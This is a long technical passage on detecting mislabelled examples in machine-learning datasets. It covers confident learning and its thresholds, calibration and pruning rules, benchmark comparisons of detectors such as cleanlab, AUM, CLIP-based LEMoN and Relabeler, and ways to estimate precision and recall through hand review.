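Confident learning starts with out-of-sample probabilities, which means that each example's probabilities come from a model that did not train on it. Cross-validation, which Brodley and Friedl also used for their filters, produces these probabilities for the whole training set. With four folds, each of four models trains on three quarters of the data and predicts class probabilities for the remaining quarter.

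Confident learning does not work with in-sample probabilities, because a network that has memorised a wrong label gives that label a probability close to 1. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two networks for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the human labels wrong. By the end of training, the networks' predictions differed from the given label for at most 1% of the mislabelled images.

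The next step is to compute a threshold for each class:

t_j = mean predicted probability of class j among the examples labelled j

An example counts as a probable member of class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method assigns it to the most probable of them. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out. The counts form a table called the confident joint, whose entry C_ij is the number of examples labelled i that probably belong to class j. The diagonal entries count labels that are probably correct, and the off-diagonal entries count probable errors.

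Here is an example with eight images.

| Given label | Cat probability | Dog probability | Most probable class | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | cat | cat |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | dog | dog |
| dog | 0.40 | 0.60 | dog | – |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | cat | – |

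The threshold for "cat" is the mean of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, which is 0.65. The threshold for "dog" is the mean of 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.70. The fourth image labelled "cat" has a dog probability of 0.8, so it counts as a probable dog. The last two images labelled "dog" miss both thresholds, so they count as neither class. Cat is the most probable class for the last one, but its cat probability of 0.6 is below 0.65.

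The confident joint therefore has 3 probable cats and 1 probable dog among the images labelled "cat", and 0 probable cats and 2 probable dogs among those labelled "dog". It covers only six of the eight images. Calibration corrects for this by scaling each row to the size of its class and dividing by the size of the dataset:

Q_ij = (C_ij / Σ_k C_ik) · n_i / n

Here n_i is the number of examples labelled i, and n is the total. The "cat" row already adds up to four, so it stays the same, while the "dog" row doubles to 0 and 4. The only nonzero off-diagonal entry is the one dog labelled "cat", so the estimated noise rate is one in eight.

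A simpler detector flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label. It would flag two of the eight images, the fourth "cat" and the last "dog". Which method does better here depends on whether that last image really shows a dog. Calibration assumes that errors are as common among the uncounted examples in each row as among the counted ones. The two images labelled "dog" that passed a threshold are weak evidence about the two that did not, because those two are more doubtful.

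### Why each class has its own threshold

Classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others, especially when some classes are much larger. Suppose a classifier assigns an average dog probability of 0.9 to images labelled "dog", but an average fox probability of only 0.4 to images labelled "fox", because the training set has few foxes. The simpler detector would keep an image labelled "dog" with a dog probability of 0.5 and a fox probability of 0.45. Confident learning counts it as a probable fox, because 0.45 is above the fox average and 0.5 is below the dog average.

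Class thresholds can therefore add flags as well as remove them. In experiments by Northcutt and colleagues, the thresholds led to fewer flags than the simpler detector on CIFAR-10 but more on ImageNet. For example, with the thresholds, 645 ImageNet images labelled "projectile" counted as probable missiles, whereas "missile" was the most probable class for only 494 images with that label.

An example with a low probability for every class usually doesn't reach any class's threshold, so it isn't counted. Northcutt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because images that belong to none of the classes don't distort the counts. But a rule that flags only counted errors leaves these open-set examples in the training set.

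### Choosing which examples to flag

Northcutt and colleagues tested four ways of turning the counts into a flagged set:

- Off-diagonal counts: flag every example that counts as a probable member of a class other than its label.
- Prune by class: for each label, add up the calibrated number of errors and flag that many examples, starting with those that have the lowest probability for their given label.
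- Prune by noise rate: for each pair of classes i and j, flag n · Q_ij of the examples labelled i, starting with those whose probability for j exceeds their probability for i by the most.
- Both: flag only the examples that both pruning rules select.

MIT CSAIL's lecture *Label Errors and Confident Learning* illustrates the estimate with dogs, foxes and cows. Of 100 images, 40 are labelled "dog", and an estimated 10 of those are foxes and 5 are cows. Pruning by class flags the 15 images labelled "dog" with the lowest dog probability. Pruning by noise rate flags the 10 that look most like foxes rather than dogs, and the 5 that look most like cows rather than dogs.

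The two pruning rules use calibrated numbers, so they can flag more examples than the off-diagonal rule. Suppose 100 images are labelled "dog", and 60 are counted as dogs, 20 as other animals, and 20 reach no threshold. The off-diagonal rule flags 20 images. The calibrated estimate is 100 × 20/80 = 25 errors, so pruning by class flags 25 images.

Removing flagged examples changes the balance between the classes. To compensate, Northcutt and colleagues multiply the loss of each remaining example by a weight for its class. The weight is the estimated number of examples that truly belong to the class, divided by the estimated number of those that are labelled correctly. In the eight-image example, an estimated five images are dogs and four of those are labelled "dog", so each remaining dog has a weight of 1.25.

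### When the counts are exact

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the confident joint can find every label error exactly. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. As in the theory of small-loss selection, T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j. For an example of true class i, an ideal model outputs exactly these probabilities.

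With an ideal model, the method puts every example in the right cell of the table if the noise meets the same two conditions as for small-loss selection (T_ii > T_ij and T_jj > T_ij whenever i and j differ). The threshold t_j is then the average of T_ij over all the examples labelled j. An average cannot exceed its largest term, which is T_jj, so every real member of class j reaches the threshold. An example may also reach the thresholds of other classes, but the method then picks the most probable class, which is the true one.

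With ideal probabilities, the simpler detector also makes no mistakes, so this first theorem does not show that thresholds are useful. Thresholds help when the probabilities are wrong. If a model adds the same amount to every cat probability, or multiplies them all by the same positive number, the cat threshold changes in the same way and the same images pass it. The same change may make the simpler detector classify everything as a cat.

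The main theorem also allows a separate error in the probability of every example and class. The count remains exact as long as each error differs from the average error for that class by less than the distance between the ideal probability and the ideal threshold, so that no error moves a probability across its threshold. The theorem requires only the second of the two noise conditions, but it assumes that no example reaches more than one threshold. It also assumes a very large dataset in which the errors have the same average among examples labelled j as among all examples.

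How much error this permits depends on the noise rate. With two equally common classes and symmetric noise, the ideal probability of "cat" for a real cat is 1 − η, and the ideal threshold is (1 − η)² + η². The difference is η(1 − 2η):

| Noise rate | Ideal cat probability for a cat | Threshold | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.905 | 4.5 points |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 12 points |
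| 40% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 8 points |

Real networks often make larger errors on individual images than the theorem allows, so it does not guarantee exact results for them. If a mislabelled cat's cat probability falls below the threshold, the image is not counted and the off-diagonal rule misses it. This is a particular problem at low noise rates, where the threshold is very close to the ideal probability.

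### When the noise depends on the example

With instance-dependent noise, even a perfect model can give the wrong count. Suppose a dataset has 100 correctly labelled dogs and 100 cats. Of the cats, 80 are in sharp photographs, of which 5% are labelled "dog", and 20 are in blurred photographs, of which 60% are labelled "dog". That makes 4 + 12 = 16 errors.

A perfect model of these labels gives the sharp cats a cat probability of 0.95 and the blurred ones 0.4. The thresholds are 0.90 for "cat" and 0.93 for "dog". The four sharp cats labelled "dog" count as errors because their cat probability is above the "cat" threshold. The 12 blurred cats labelled "dog" reach neither threshold, since their dog probability is only 0.6. After calibration, the estimate is about 4.5 errors, while the true number is 16. The simpler detector flags the same four errors, along with the eight blurred cats that have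 the right label.

The confident joint assumes that one error rate for each pair of classes describes the whole dataset. If every example can have its own error rates, the number of rates to estimate grows with the size of the dataset, as *Centrality and Consistency* (2022) points out. Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that, without strong assumptions about the data, no method that learns from noisy labels alone can guarantee an error below a level proportional to the average noise rate.

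Confident learning can still be useful when its assumption fails. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with noise that depended either on the class alone or on the image as well. At noise levels of 20% and 40%, image-dependent noise lowered accuracy more on average. Confident learning and Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, had the strongest results, but neither was best in every setting.

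### The original experiments

Northcutt and colleagues added asymmetric noise to CIFAR-10, using randomly generated error rates for each pair of classes. They made 20%, 40% or 70% of the labels wrong and also varied the sparsity, the share of class pairs with no errors between them. At a sparsity of 0.6, all the errors fall within 40% of the pairs, as happens when people confuse only certain classes. They computed probabilities with four-fold cross-validation, removed the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest.

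The next table gives their results at zero sparsity. The noise in the kept set follows from the reported precision and recall.

| Labels wrong | Rule | Detection precision | Detection recall | Noise in kept set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | every disagreement | 56% | 98% | 0.6% | 89.6% |
| 20% | off-diagonal counts | 67% | 86% | 3.8% | 91.1% |
| 20% | prune by class | 64% | 96% | 1.1% | 90.5% |
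| 20% | prune by noise rate | 65% | 93% | 2.0% | 90.7% |
| 40% | every disagreement | 74% | 97% | 2.5% | 83.9% |
| 40% | off-diagonal counts | 78% | 91% | 6.8% | 86.7% |
| 40% | prune by class | 76% | 94% | 4.8% | 84.8% |
| 40% | prune by noise rate | 82% | 88% | 8.4% | 87.1% |

Flagging every disagreement left the fewest errors in the training set but led to the lowest accuracy. At 20% noise, it removed about 7,700 correctly labelled images, compared with 4,200 for the off-diagonal rule. This differs from the results of Brodley and Friedl, whose majority filter usually beat the more cautious consensus filter once errors were common. One likely reason is that Northcutt and colleagues trained the final networks with Co-teaching, assuming half the original noise rate. Co-teaching can filter out some errors that the detector missed, but it cannot recover correct images that the detector removed.

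Using Co-teaching also makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement over other methods came from confident learning. The comparison measured test accuracy and included ordinary training, Co-teaching alone, Mixup and INCV, which repeatedly uses cross-validation to select examples whose labels agree with the predictions.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 40% noise, sparsity 0.6 | 70% noise |
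|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, off-diagonal counts | 91.1% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 32.4% |
| INCV | 87.8% | 84.4% | 73.6% | 28.3% |
| Mixup | 85.6% | 76.1% | 59.8% | 32.2% |
| Co-teaching | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.1% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary training | 78.4% | 60.2% | 57.3% | 27.0% |

Confident learning had the clearest advantage at 40% noise and high sparsity, where the errors concentrate on a few pairs of classes. At 70% noise, every method did badly. With only 30% of the labels right, examples from some classes probably receive a particular wrong label more often than the correct one, which violates the theory's conditions.

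The estimated error rates were less accurate than the test results might suggest. At 20% and 40% noise, entries in the calibrated table were typically off by 0.004. That is almost as large as the average off-diagonal entry at 40% noise, which is 0.0044 (0.4 divided among the 90 off-diagonal entries for ten classes). In one case, at a sparsity of 0.6, cars labelled "plane" made up 0.5% of the dataset, but the estimate was 2.6%. The table is therefore better for finding which classes people confuse than for measuring each error rate exactly.

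#### ImageNet

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on real errors by applying it to ImageNet without adding noise. They checked a random sample of 500 flagged images by hand and found problems with 58% of them. These included images that show several objects or whose classes overlap, so the share of plain labelling errors was lower.

Northcutt and colleagues then removed between 20% and 100% of the flagged images and trained new networks. ResNet-18, which scores about 69% on ImageNet, scored 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than when they removed the same number of images at random. For the larger ResNet-50, the difference was 0.5 to 1.2 points, but they ran each of those experiments only once. The differences were larger on the 20 noisiest classes, at 2.0 to 3.3 points for ResNet-18.

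Random removal is a weak comparison, because it makes the training set smaller without making it cleaner. Compared with training on all the images, the improvement was smaller, and according to the MIT CSAIL lecture it appeared only when fewer than 100,000 images were removed. The validation set also still contained errors, which could hide part of the benefit.

#### Amazon reviews

Northcutt and colleagues also tested a simple text classifier on Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars. The classes were very uneven, with five-star reviews making up about 79% of the data. They estimated that less than 4% of the original labels were wrong. To study a noisier dataset, they combined the roughly 244,000 reviews that their methods had flagged with a random sample of the others, about a million reviews in total.

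After 20 epochs, removing flagged reviews raised test accuracy from 86.3% to 89.8%. After 50 epochs, accuracy had fallen to 84.4% without removal but was 90.1% with it. But the experiment favours confident learning, because the noisy part of the training set consisted of reviews that the method had already flagged. Flagging every review whose label differed from the classifier's prediction did almost as well, with 89.2% after 20 epochs and 90.0% after 50. The flagged reviews also included sarcastic ones with correct ratings, which the classifier misread because it only averages over the words.

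### What cleanlab does by default

Northcutt and colleagues released their method as cleanlab, an open-source Python package. The function `find_label_issues`, in its `filter` module, takes the given labels and a table of predicted probabilities and returns a flag for each example. The function does not train a model, so the user has to supply the probabilities. The documentation recommends computing them by cross-validation.

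The package's default rule is to prune by noise rate, whereas the paper's default was the off-diagonal rule, which the package now offers as the option `confident_learning`. Two studies that both report using confident learning may therefore have flagged different examples. The package also offers pruning by class, a combination of the two pruning rules, and a simpler detector that flags every example whose predicted label differs from its given label. Two other options estimate the total number of errors and then flag that many examples from a single ranking of the whole dataset.

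Other settings control how many examples the function flags. The user can have it flag only a fraction of the estimated errors, or require it to leave a minimum number of examples unflagged in each class. The default minimum is one, which gives rare classes little protection. The function can also list the flagged examples with the most suspicious first, which is useful for human review.

### Poorly calibrated probabilities

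A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images it gives an 80% probability of being a cat are cats. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, show how poor calibration can mislead a detector. They made a two-class dataset with only 10% of the points in one class, and mislabelled five points in each class. The ten points with the lowest predicted probability for their label all came from the small class, because the model was less confident about it. After calibration, the ten most suspicious points came from both classes.

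To fix this, Chibane and colleagues use a held-out set of examples to adjust the probabilities before looking for errors. They tried isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from predicted to observed frequencies, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve. Detection improved significantly across 19 text and tabular datasets. In the main tests, the held-out examples had correct labels, which a practitioner may not have, but they report that calibration was also robust to noisy labels and small held-out sets.

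These results apply only partly to the full method, because the version of confident learning tested ranks all examples by the average out-of-sample probability of their given label and does not use class thresholds. Thresholds correct for a model that is uniformly less confident about one class, but not for a model that is overconfident about some examples of a class and underconfident about others. Kuan and Mueller proposed a simpler correction for the ranking, which subtracts each class's average confidence before comparing examples. Chibane and colleagues consider this correction useful but heuristic.

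Jakubik and colleagues instead improve the probabilities with Monte Carlo dropout. The network classifies each example many times, each time with a different random set of units switched off, and the method averages the resulting probabilities. Difficult examples then tend to have less extreme probabilities, so fewer of them reach the threshold of a wrong class. Compared with ordinary probabilities and pruning by noise rate, this raised detection precision by 12.2% on average. The total improvement rose to 25.8% when the method also considered how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes.

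### The cost of cross-validation

Four-fold cross-validation requires four extra training runs, each on three quarters of the data. On CIFAR-10, this took Northcutt and colleagues about an hour, and finding the errors took less than a minute. INCV, which repeats cross-validation several times, took between 6 and 20 hours. For a large model that takes weeks to train, four extra runs may be impractical.

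Using an existing model that was not trained on the dataset is a way to get out-of-sample probabilities with less computation. Northcutt and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet to find label errors in WebVision, a set of over a million web images in 1,000 classes. Finding the errors took three minutes on a laptop. This method works only if the existing model already predicts the classes used in the dataset.

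Other detectors avoid the extra training runs. Pickler and colleagues found that most methods other than confident learning do better with in-sample scores, which a single training run provides. Li and colleagues use the gradients of a model that has already finished training. A cat labelled "dog" has a gradient unlike those of typical dogs, and changing its label to "cat" makes the gradient resemble those of typical cats. Their method flags an example if changing its label improves this match. It checked 5,000 images in 14 to 27 seconds, while confident learning took about 100 times as long. Test accuracy was similar whichever method was used to flag examples for removal.

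### Many classes and similar classes

The number of error rates to estimate grows with the square of the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and 9,900 ordered pairs of different classes. If 40% of the labels are wrong, each pair has only about two errors on average, too few for a reliable estimate. The thresholds also become less reliable, since each depends on about 500 images instead of the 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

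Pruning by class reduces this problem because it needs only the total number of errors for each label, not the number for each pair. The cleanlab options that use a single ranking need only the total for the whole dataset. Both approaches discard information about which classes people confuse, and a single ranking is again vulnerable to differences in confidence between classes.

Similar classes cause a different problem. If the model cannot tell two classes apart, correctly labelled examples of one can reach the threshold of the other. In ImageNet, 437 images labelled "green lizard" counted as probable chameleons, and 435 images labelled "chameleon" counted as probable green lizards. The counts alone don't show whether the labellers often confused the two animals or the network did.

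In other cases, the classes overlap. ImageNet contains two separate classes called "maillot", and confident learning counted 417 images from one as probable members of the other. It also counted 539 images labelled "tub" as probable bathtubs, although both labels are correct because a bathtub is a tub. Deleting such images removes good data without fixing the overlap. The MIT CSAIL lecture recommends keeping only one of the two classes. The largest off-diagonal counts show where to look for overlaps, so it makes sense to check them before removing individual examples.

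## How accurately detectors find errors, and how to check one on your own data

Small-loss selection and confident learning both depend on a classifier that can tell the true classes apart, so its accuracy limits how well they find errors. The limit is easiest to calculate for the simplest detector, which flags an example when the classifier's prediction differs from the given label.

### How classifier accuracy limits detection

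Let q be the classifier's accuracy, measured against the true classes, and assume that it is the same for correctly labelled and mislabelled examples. The detector keeps a correctly labelled example whenever the prediction is right, so it keeps a share q of them. It keeps a mislabelled example only if the classifier makes a mistake and the mistake matches the wrong label. With K classes, symmetric noise and evenly spread mistakes, this happens with probability (1 − q)/(K − 1). Wen, Kalander and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels*, derive the purity of the kept set from these two shares:

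purity = (1 − η)q / [(1 − η)q + η(1 − q)/(K − 1)]

Suppose there are 10 classes, 40% of the labels are wrong and the classifier is 80% accurate. The correctly labelled examples that the detector keeps make up 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the dataset, and the mislabelled examples it keeps make up 0.4 × 0.2/9 = 0.9%. Purity, the share of kept examples that are correctly labelled, is therefore 98%.

The result is worse if the classifier confuses the same classes as the labellers. Suppose every mislabelled cat is labelled "dog", and the classifier predicts "dog" for every cat it gets wrong. Each mistake on a mislabelled cat then matches the wrong label, so the division by 9 no longer applies. If the same is true of every class, the errors the detector keeps make up 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the dataset, and purity falls to 86%. The detector still keeps 80% of the correctly labelled examples.

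| Classifier accuracy | Purity, 40% symmetric noise | Purity, 40% noise, mistakes match the wrong labels | Detection precision, 5% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95.3% | 69.2% | 11% |
| 80% | 98.2% | 85.7% | 20% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 93.1% | 34% |
| 95% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 51% |

The last column shows why detectors flag so many correct labels in fairly clean data. At 5% noise, a classifier with 80% accuracy makes mistakes that cause it to wrongly flag 19% of the dataset, while the real errors it flags are only 4.9%. Detection precision reaches 50% only when the classifier's error rate is about as low as the noise rate.

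Wen and colleagues tested a stronger version of this detector on CIFAR-10. They ran ten-fold cross-validation five times and kept the images whose label matched the prediction in at least two runs. At 40% noise, 98.6% of the kept images were correctly labelled, and the kept set contained 90.4% of all correctly labelled images (27,130 of 30,000). At 80% noise, these figures fell to 72.8% and 66.0%. With no added noise, the method still flagged 3,341 of the 50,000 images. Requiring more runs to agree makes the kept set purer but loses more correctly labelled images, and only a more accurate classifier improves both.

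The formula probably overestimates how accurately detectors find errors in real data. Labellers and classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same hard images, so a classifier is likely to be less accurate on mislabelled examples than on the rest.

### A benchmark of 17 settings

Pickler and colleagues compared detectors on image and tabular datasets. They broke each detector down into three choices: whether the scores are in-sample or out-of-sample, how to measure disagreement between the prediction and the label, and how to combine the scores from different epochs. They also tested eight new combinations of these choices.

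Each detector flags as many examples as there are errors, so its false negative rate is enough to score it. A detector that flags examples at random has a false negative rate of 1 − η, which is 80% at 20% noise and 60% at 40% noise. The rates can therefore be compared between methods on one dataset, but not between datasets with different amounts of noise.

The next table gives the false negative rates on images. The human labels of CIFAR-10N come in a cleaner "aggregate" version and the noisier "worst" one. Food-101N contains web photographs of dishes. The two pruning rules come from confident learning and use out-of-sample probabilities, while the three scores are computed in-sample.

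| Dataset and noise | Last-epoch loss | Averaged logit margin | Margin of averaged probabilities | Prune by class | Prune by noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% pairflip | 13.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 33.1% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 8.5% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pairflip | 49.3% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 63.1% | 37.7% |
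| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 12.6% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 13.7% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 9.6% | 8.1% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10N aggregate, 9% | 33.9% | 23.9% | 23.4% | 37.4% | 41.6% |
| CIFAR-10N worst, 40% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 12.6% | 16.5% | 20.5% |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3% | 29.1% | 28.4% | 38.4% | 38.3% |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8% | 37.7% | 35.1% | 44.7% | 60.1% |

The most reliable score was the margin of averaged probabilities, one of the new combinations. It averages each class's predicted probability over all epochs, then computes the margin from the logarithms of those averages. It had the lowest false negative rate on three of the four datasets with real errors and came close to the best elsewhere. On Food-101N, the averaged probability of the given label had a slightly lower false negative rate, 33.1%.

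The choice of score matters most for pairflip noise. On CIFAR-100, the network trained with 20% pairflip noise had a higher test accuracy (68.8%) than the one trained with 20% symmetric noise (63.7%), yet the last-epoch loss missed four times as many errors with pairflip noise. This fits the calculation above, in which the network's mistakes hurt detection more when they match the wrong labels.

Confident learning did worse than the averaged scores throughout the table. Its rules normally determine how many examples to flag, and the benchmark's use of a different number may have put them at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the number of flags each rule produces, and the margin of averaged probabilities still missed fewer errors. With the number produced by pruning by noise rate, the margin missed 27% of the errors on Food-101N, compared with 52%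 for the rule itself. On Clothing1M the difference was only about one percentage point.

On seven tabular datasets with 20% symmetric noise, false negative rates depended more on the dataset than on the method. The margin of averaged probabilities missed 0.2% of errors in a mushroom dataset and 31% in a set of 1,700 fetal heart recordings. CTRL, which groups examples by the shape of their loss curves, did best on the heart recordings, missing 21%. But CTRL did badly on several image datasets, even though the benchmark supplied the true noise rate.

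#### How much noise remains

Let m be the false negative rate. When a detector flags as many examples as there are errors, removing them leaves

noise in the kept set = ηm/(1 − η)

On Clothing1M, the best score missed 28.4% of the errors, so 0.383 × 0.284/0.617 = 17.6% of the examples kept are still mislabelled. The detector also discarded 17.6% of the correctly labelled examples, because it wrongly flagged exactly as many examples as it missed. The same calculation gives 8.5% for the noisier version of CIFAR-10N and 8.0% for Food-101N.

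Detectors can fail when most of the labels in a class are wrong. In one Clothing1M class, 149 labels are correct and 1,185 are wrong, and most detectors did no better there than random flagging. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a similar problem in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Many of the labelling errors arose because the boundaries between categories were never specified, so the same mistakes recur throughout the dataset. A model trained on these labels learns the mistakes and becomes confident in the wrong labels.

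### Why in-sample scores did well

In-sample scores did as well as out-of-sample scores, or better, for most methods in the benchmark, even though a network can memorise the wrong labels it trains on, which should give out-of-sample scores an advantage. One reason is that the in-sample scores came from all of training, including the epochs before the network had memorised much. Pickler and colleagues also stopped training when accuracy on a noisy validation set was highest, which was usually before heavy memorisation.

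They suggest two further explanations but did not test them. Each model in cross-validation trains on less data, so it is less accurate. Some of these models may also be more confident than others, which distorts a ranking that combines their scores.

Lower accuracy should do the most harm when the classifier's mistakes match the wrong labels, and results on CIFAR-10 fit this. With 20% pairflip noise, switching the averaged logit margin to out-of-sample scores raised the false negative rate from 8.3% to 18.7%. With 20% symmetric noise, the same switch raised it only from 7.1% to 7.9%.

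Confident learning is the main exception. On the cleaner version of CIFAR-10N, its prune-by-class method missed 77% of the errors with in-sample probabilities and 37% with out-of-sample ones. Confident learning uses probabilities from a single epoch, so it cannot benefit from averaging across epochs.

In-sample scores can also fail when only the finished model is available. Li and colleagues measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random mislabelled example as more suspicious than a random correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Once their networks had memorised the noisier CIFAR-10N labels, the loss had an AUC of only 0.73–0.76, while their gradient-based score had 0.94–0.96. With a checkpoint from after the second epoch, the loss worked nearly as well as the stronger gradient methods. It is therefore worth saving the scores from every epoch when training on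 noisy labels.

### Detectors that use pretrained models

A detector can also use a model trained on other data, so it does not have to learn the classes from the noisy labels. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes two such detectors. SimiFeat uses a pretrained model to find similar images and compares their labels. DEFT uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and learns a text prompt for each class.

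LEMoN (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) also uses CLIP. Its score combines three distances: how poorly the image matches the text of its label, how much the label differs from those of similar images, and how much the image differs from others with similar labels. It gives less weight to neighbours that look mislabelled themselves.

The next table gives AUCs, as percentages, on datasets with human or web labelling errors.

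| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit margin (AUM) | 98.3 | 92.3 | 83.1 | 70.4 |
| Averaged probability | 98.2 | 91.8 | 85.1 | 72.2 |
| Confident learning | 89.6 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 60.7 |
| CLIP used as a classifier | 95.5 | 84.9 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| LEMoN | 98.1 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 73.1 |

Scores taken from training were slightly better on the two CIFAR datasets, but CLIP was about five points better on miniImageNet, whose images and labels come from the web. On Stanford Cars, where the labels name a car's model and year, LEMoN's lead was smaller than the variation between runs. The AUC puts confident learning at a disadvantage because here it flags examples without ranking them.

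The pretrained model has to have been trained on data from the same field. In detecting chest X-rays paired with the wrong reports, LEMoN reached 70% with a general biomedical model, 77% with a model trained from scratch on the noisy dataset itself, and 88.5% with a model trained on clean X-ray data.

*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Relabeler, a tool that combines pretrained features with training on the dataset. Relabeler first accepts the examples whose label matches that of most of their neighbours. It then trains a classifier on the accepted examples, accepts any others whose label the classifier predicts, and repeats these two steps until it finds no more. It treats the rest as suspect and tries to correct their labels.

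With 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, Relabeler left 7.5% of the labels wrong, compared with about 24% for Docta, a tool that relies on neighbours alone. But on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, Relabeler corrected few labels properly, and 20.3% were wrong afterwards, slightly more than before. On a set of computer code, also with 20% noise, it left 19.9% of the labels wrong.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined how often a label is wrong when many models disagree with it. People have relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and by one relabelling 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The study used 103 classifiers, 66 of them ordinary networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Of the images where all 66 disagreed with the label, 61% were mislabelled. Selecting the same number of images by the 66 networks' lowest average confidence in the label gave 58%. The first method found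 only about a fifth of all the errors, and the second found slightly fewer. Models that match images with text, used without training on ImageNet's labels, gave similar results when they selected the same number of images, so pretraining on other data gave no clear advantage on ImageNet.

### Checking a detector by hand

None of these results shows how well a detector will do on a new dataset. LEMoN had an AUC of 98% on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on CIFAR-10's original labels, which contain few errors, and checked the 200 most suspicious images by hand. Only 10% of those images were mislabelled.

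Someone without a correctly labelled copy of the data can estimate precision and recall by checking two random samples:

1. Run the detector and split the data into a flagged set and a kept set.
2. Draw a random sample from each, and mix them so that reviewers cannot tell which set an example came from.
3. Ask reviewers to choose a label without seeing the given one, and count the disagreements.
4. Scale the counts up to the size of each set.

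Let F be the flagged fraction of the dataset, p the share of wrong labels in the flagged sample, and e the share in the kept sample. Then

estimated noise rate = Fp + (1 − F)e

estimated recall = Fp / [Fp + (1 − F)e]

The share p is itself the estimate of detection precision, and 1 − e is the estimate of purity.

Suppose a detector flags 10,000 of 50,000 examples and keeps the other 40,000. Reviewers check 200 flagged examples and find 150 wrong labels, so precision is about 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 81%. They also check 200 kept examples and find 6 wrong labels, or 3%, with an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. At these rates, the flagged set has about 7,500 wrong labels and the kept set about 1,200, which gives an estimated noise rate of 17.4% and an estimated recall of 86%.

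The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate. Based on the interval for the kept sample, the detector could have missed anywhere from about 550 to 2,560 errors, which puts recall between 75% and 93% even if precision is exactly 75%. Checking 1,000 kept examples and finding 30 errors would narrow the recall range to between 82% and 90%. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the kept set. Even if they find no errors among 200 kept examples, up to about 1.5% of the kept set, or 600 examples here, could still be mislabelled.

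Checking only the flagged examples doesn't measure recall, and it can hide a reviewer's tendency to call every label wrong. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), an auditor reviewed 837 test items that nearly all models had answered differently from the label, and judged 722 mislabelled and another 107 unclear. Of the 218 randomly chosen controls that the auditor could decide, only 6 were mislabelled, so the auditor's strictness alone does not explain the high rate in the first group.

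#### An example from handwriting

*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on transcriptions of handwritten lines of text. The detector scores each line by its character error rate, roughly the share of characters by which the model's reading differs from the given transcription. Reviewers inspected the 50 highest-scoring lines in each test set and found real errors in 90% of them in a collection of historical Arabic manuscripts and 80% in a collection of Pashto handwriting. The rest of the 50 were correctly transcribed but hard to read.

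They also report precision and recall at different cut-offs for a set of West African manuscripts. The line counts in the next table are calculated from those figures and the 86 known errors in the test set.

| Cut-off | Lines to check | Errors found | Detection precision | Detection recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99 | 57 | 58% | 66% |
| 0.30 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 64% |
| 0.50 | 52 | 45 | 87% | 52% |
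| 0.70 | 28 | 25 | 89% | 29% |

Al-azzawi and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.25, which meant checking about 10% of the lines. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0.25 added 25 lines to check but found only two more errors. (They also report a precision of 68% for the top 50 lines in this test set, which is hard to reconcile with 87% for the top 52.)

Most of the errors below the cut-off were lines in the wrong script, usually isolated numerals. The model could read these lines, so its readings matched the transcriptions and the lines scored low. Reviewers could find such errors by checking a random sample of the kept lines, but not by checking only high-scoring lines.

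#### Mistakes by reviewers

The estimates also depend on how reliable the reviewers are. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right. The share of labels judged wrong was 11.1% in one relabelling and 15.7% in the other. Reviewers therefore need written rules for what belongs in each class, and having two people check some of the same examples shows how often they disagree.

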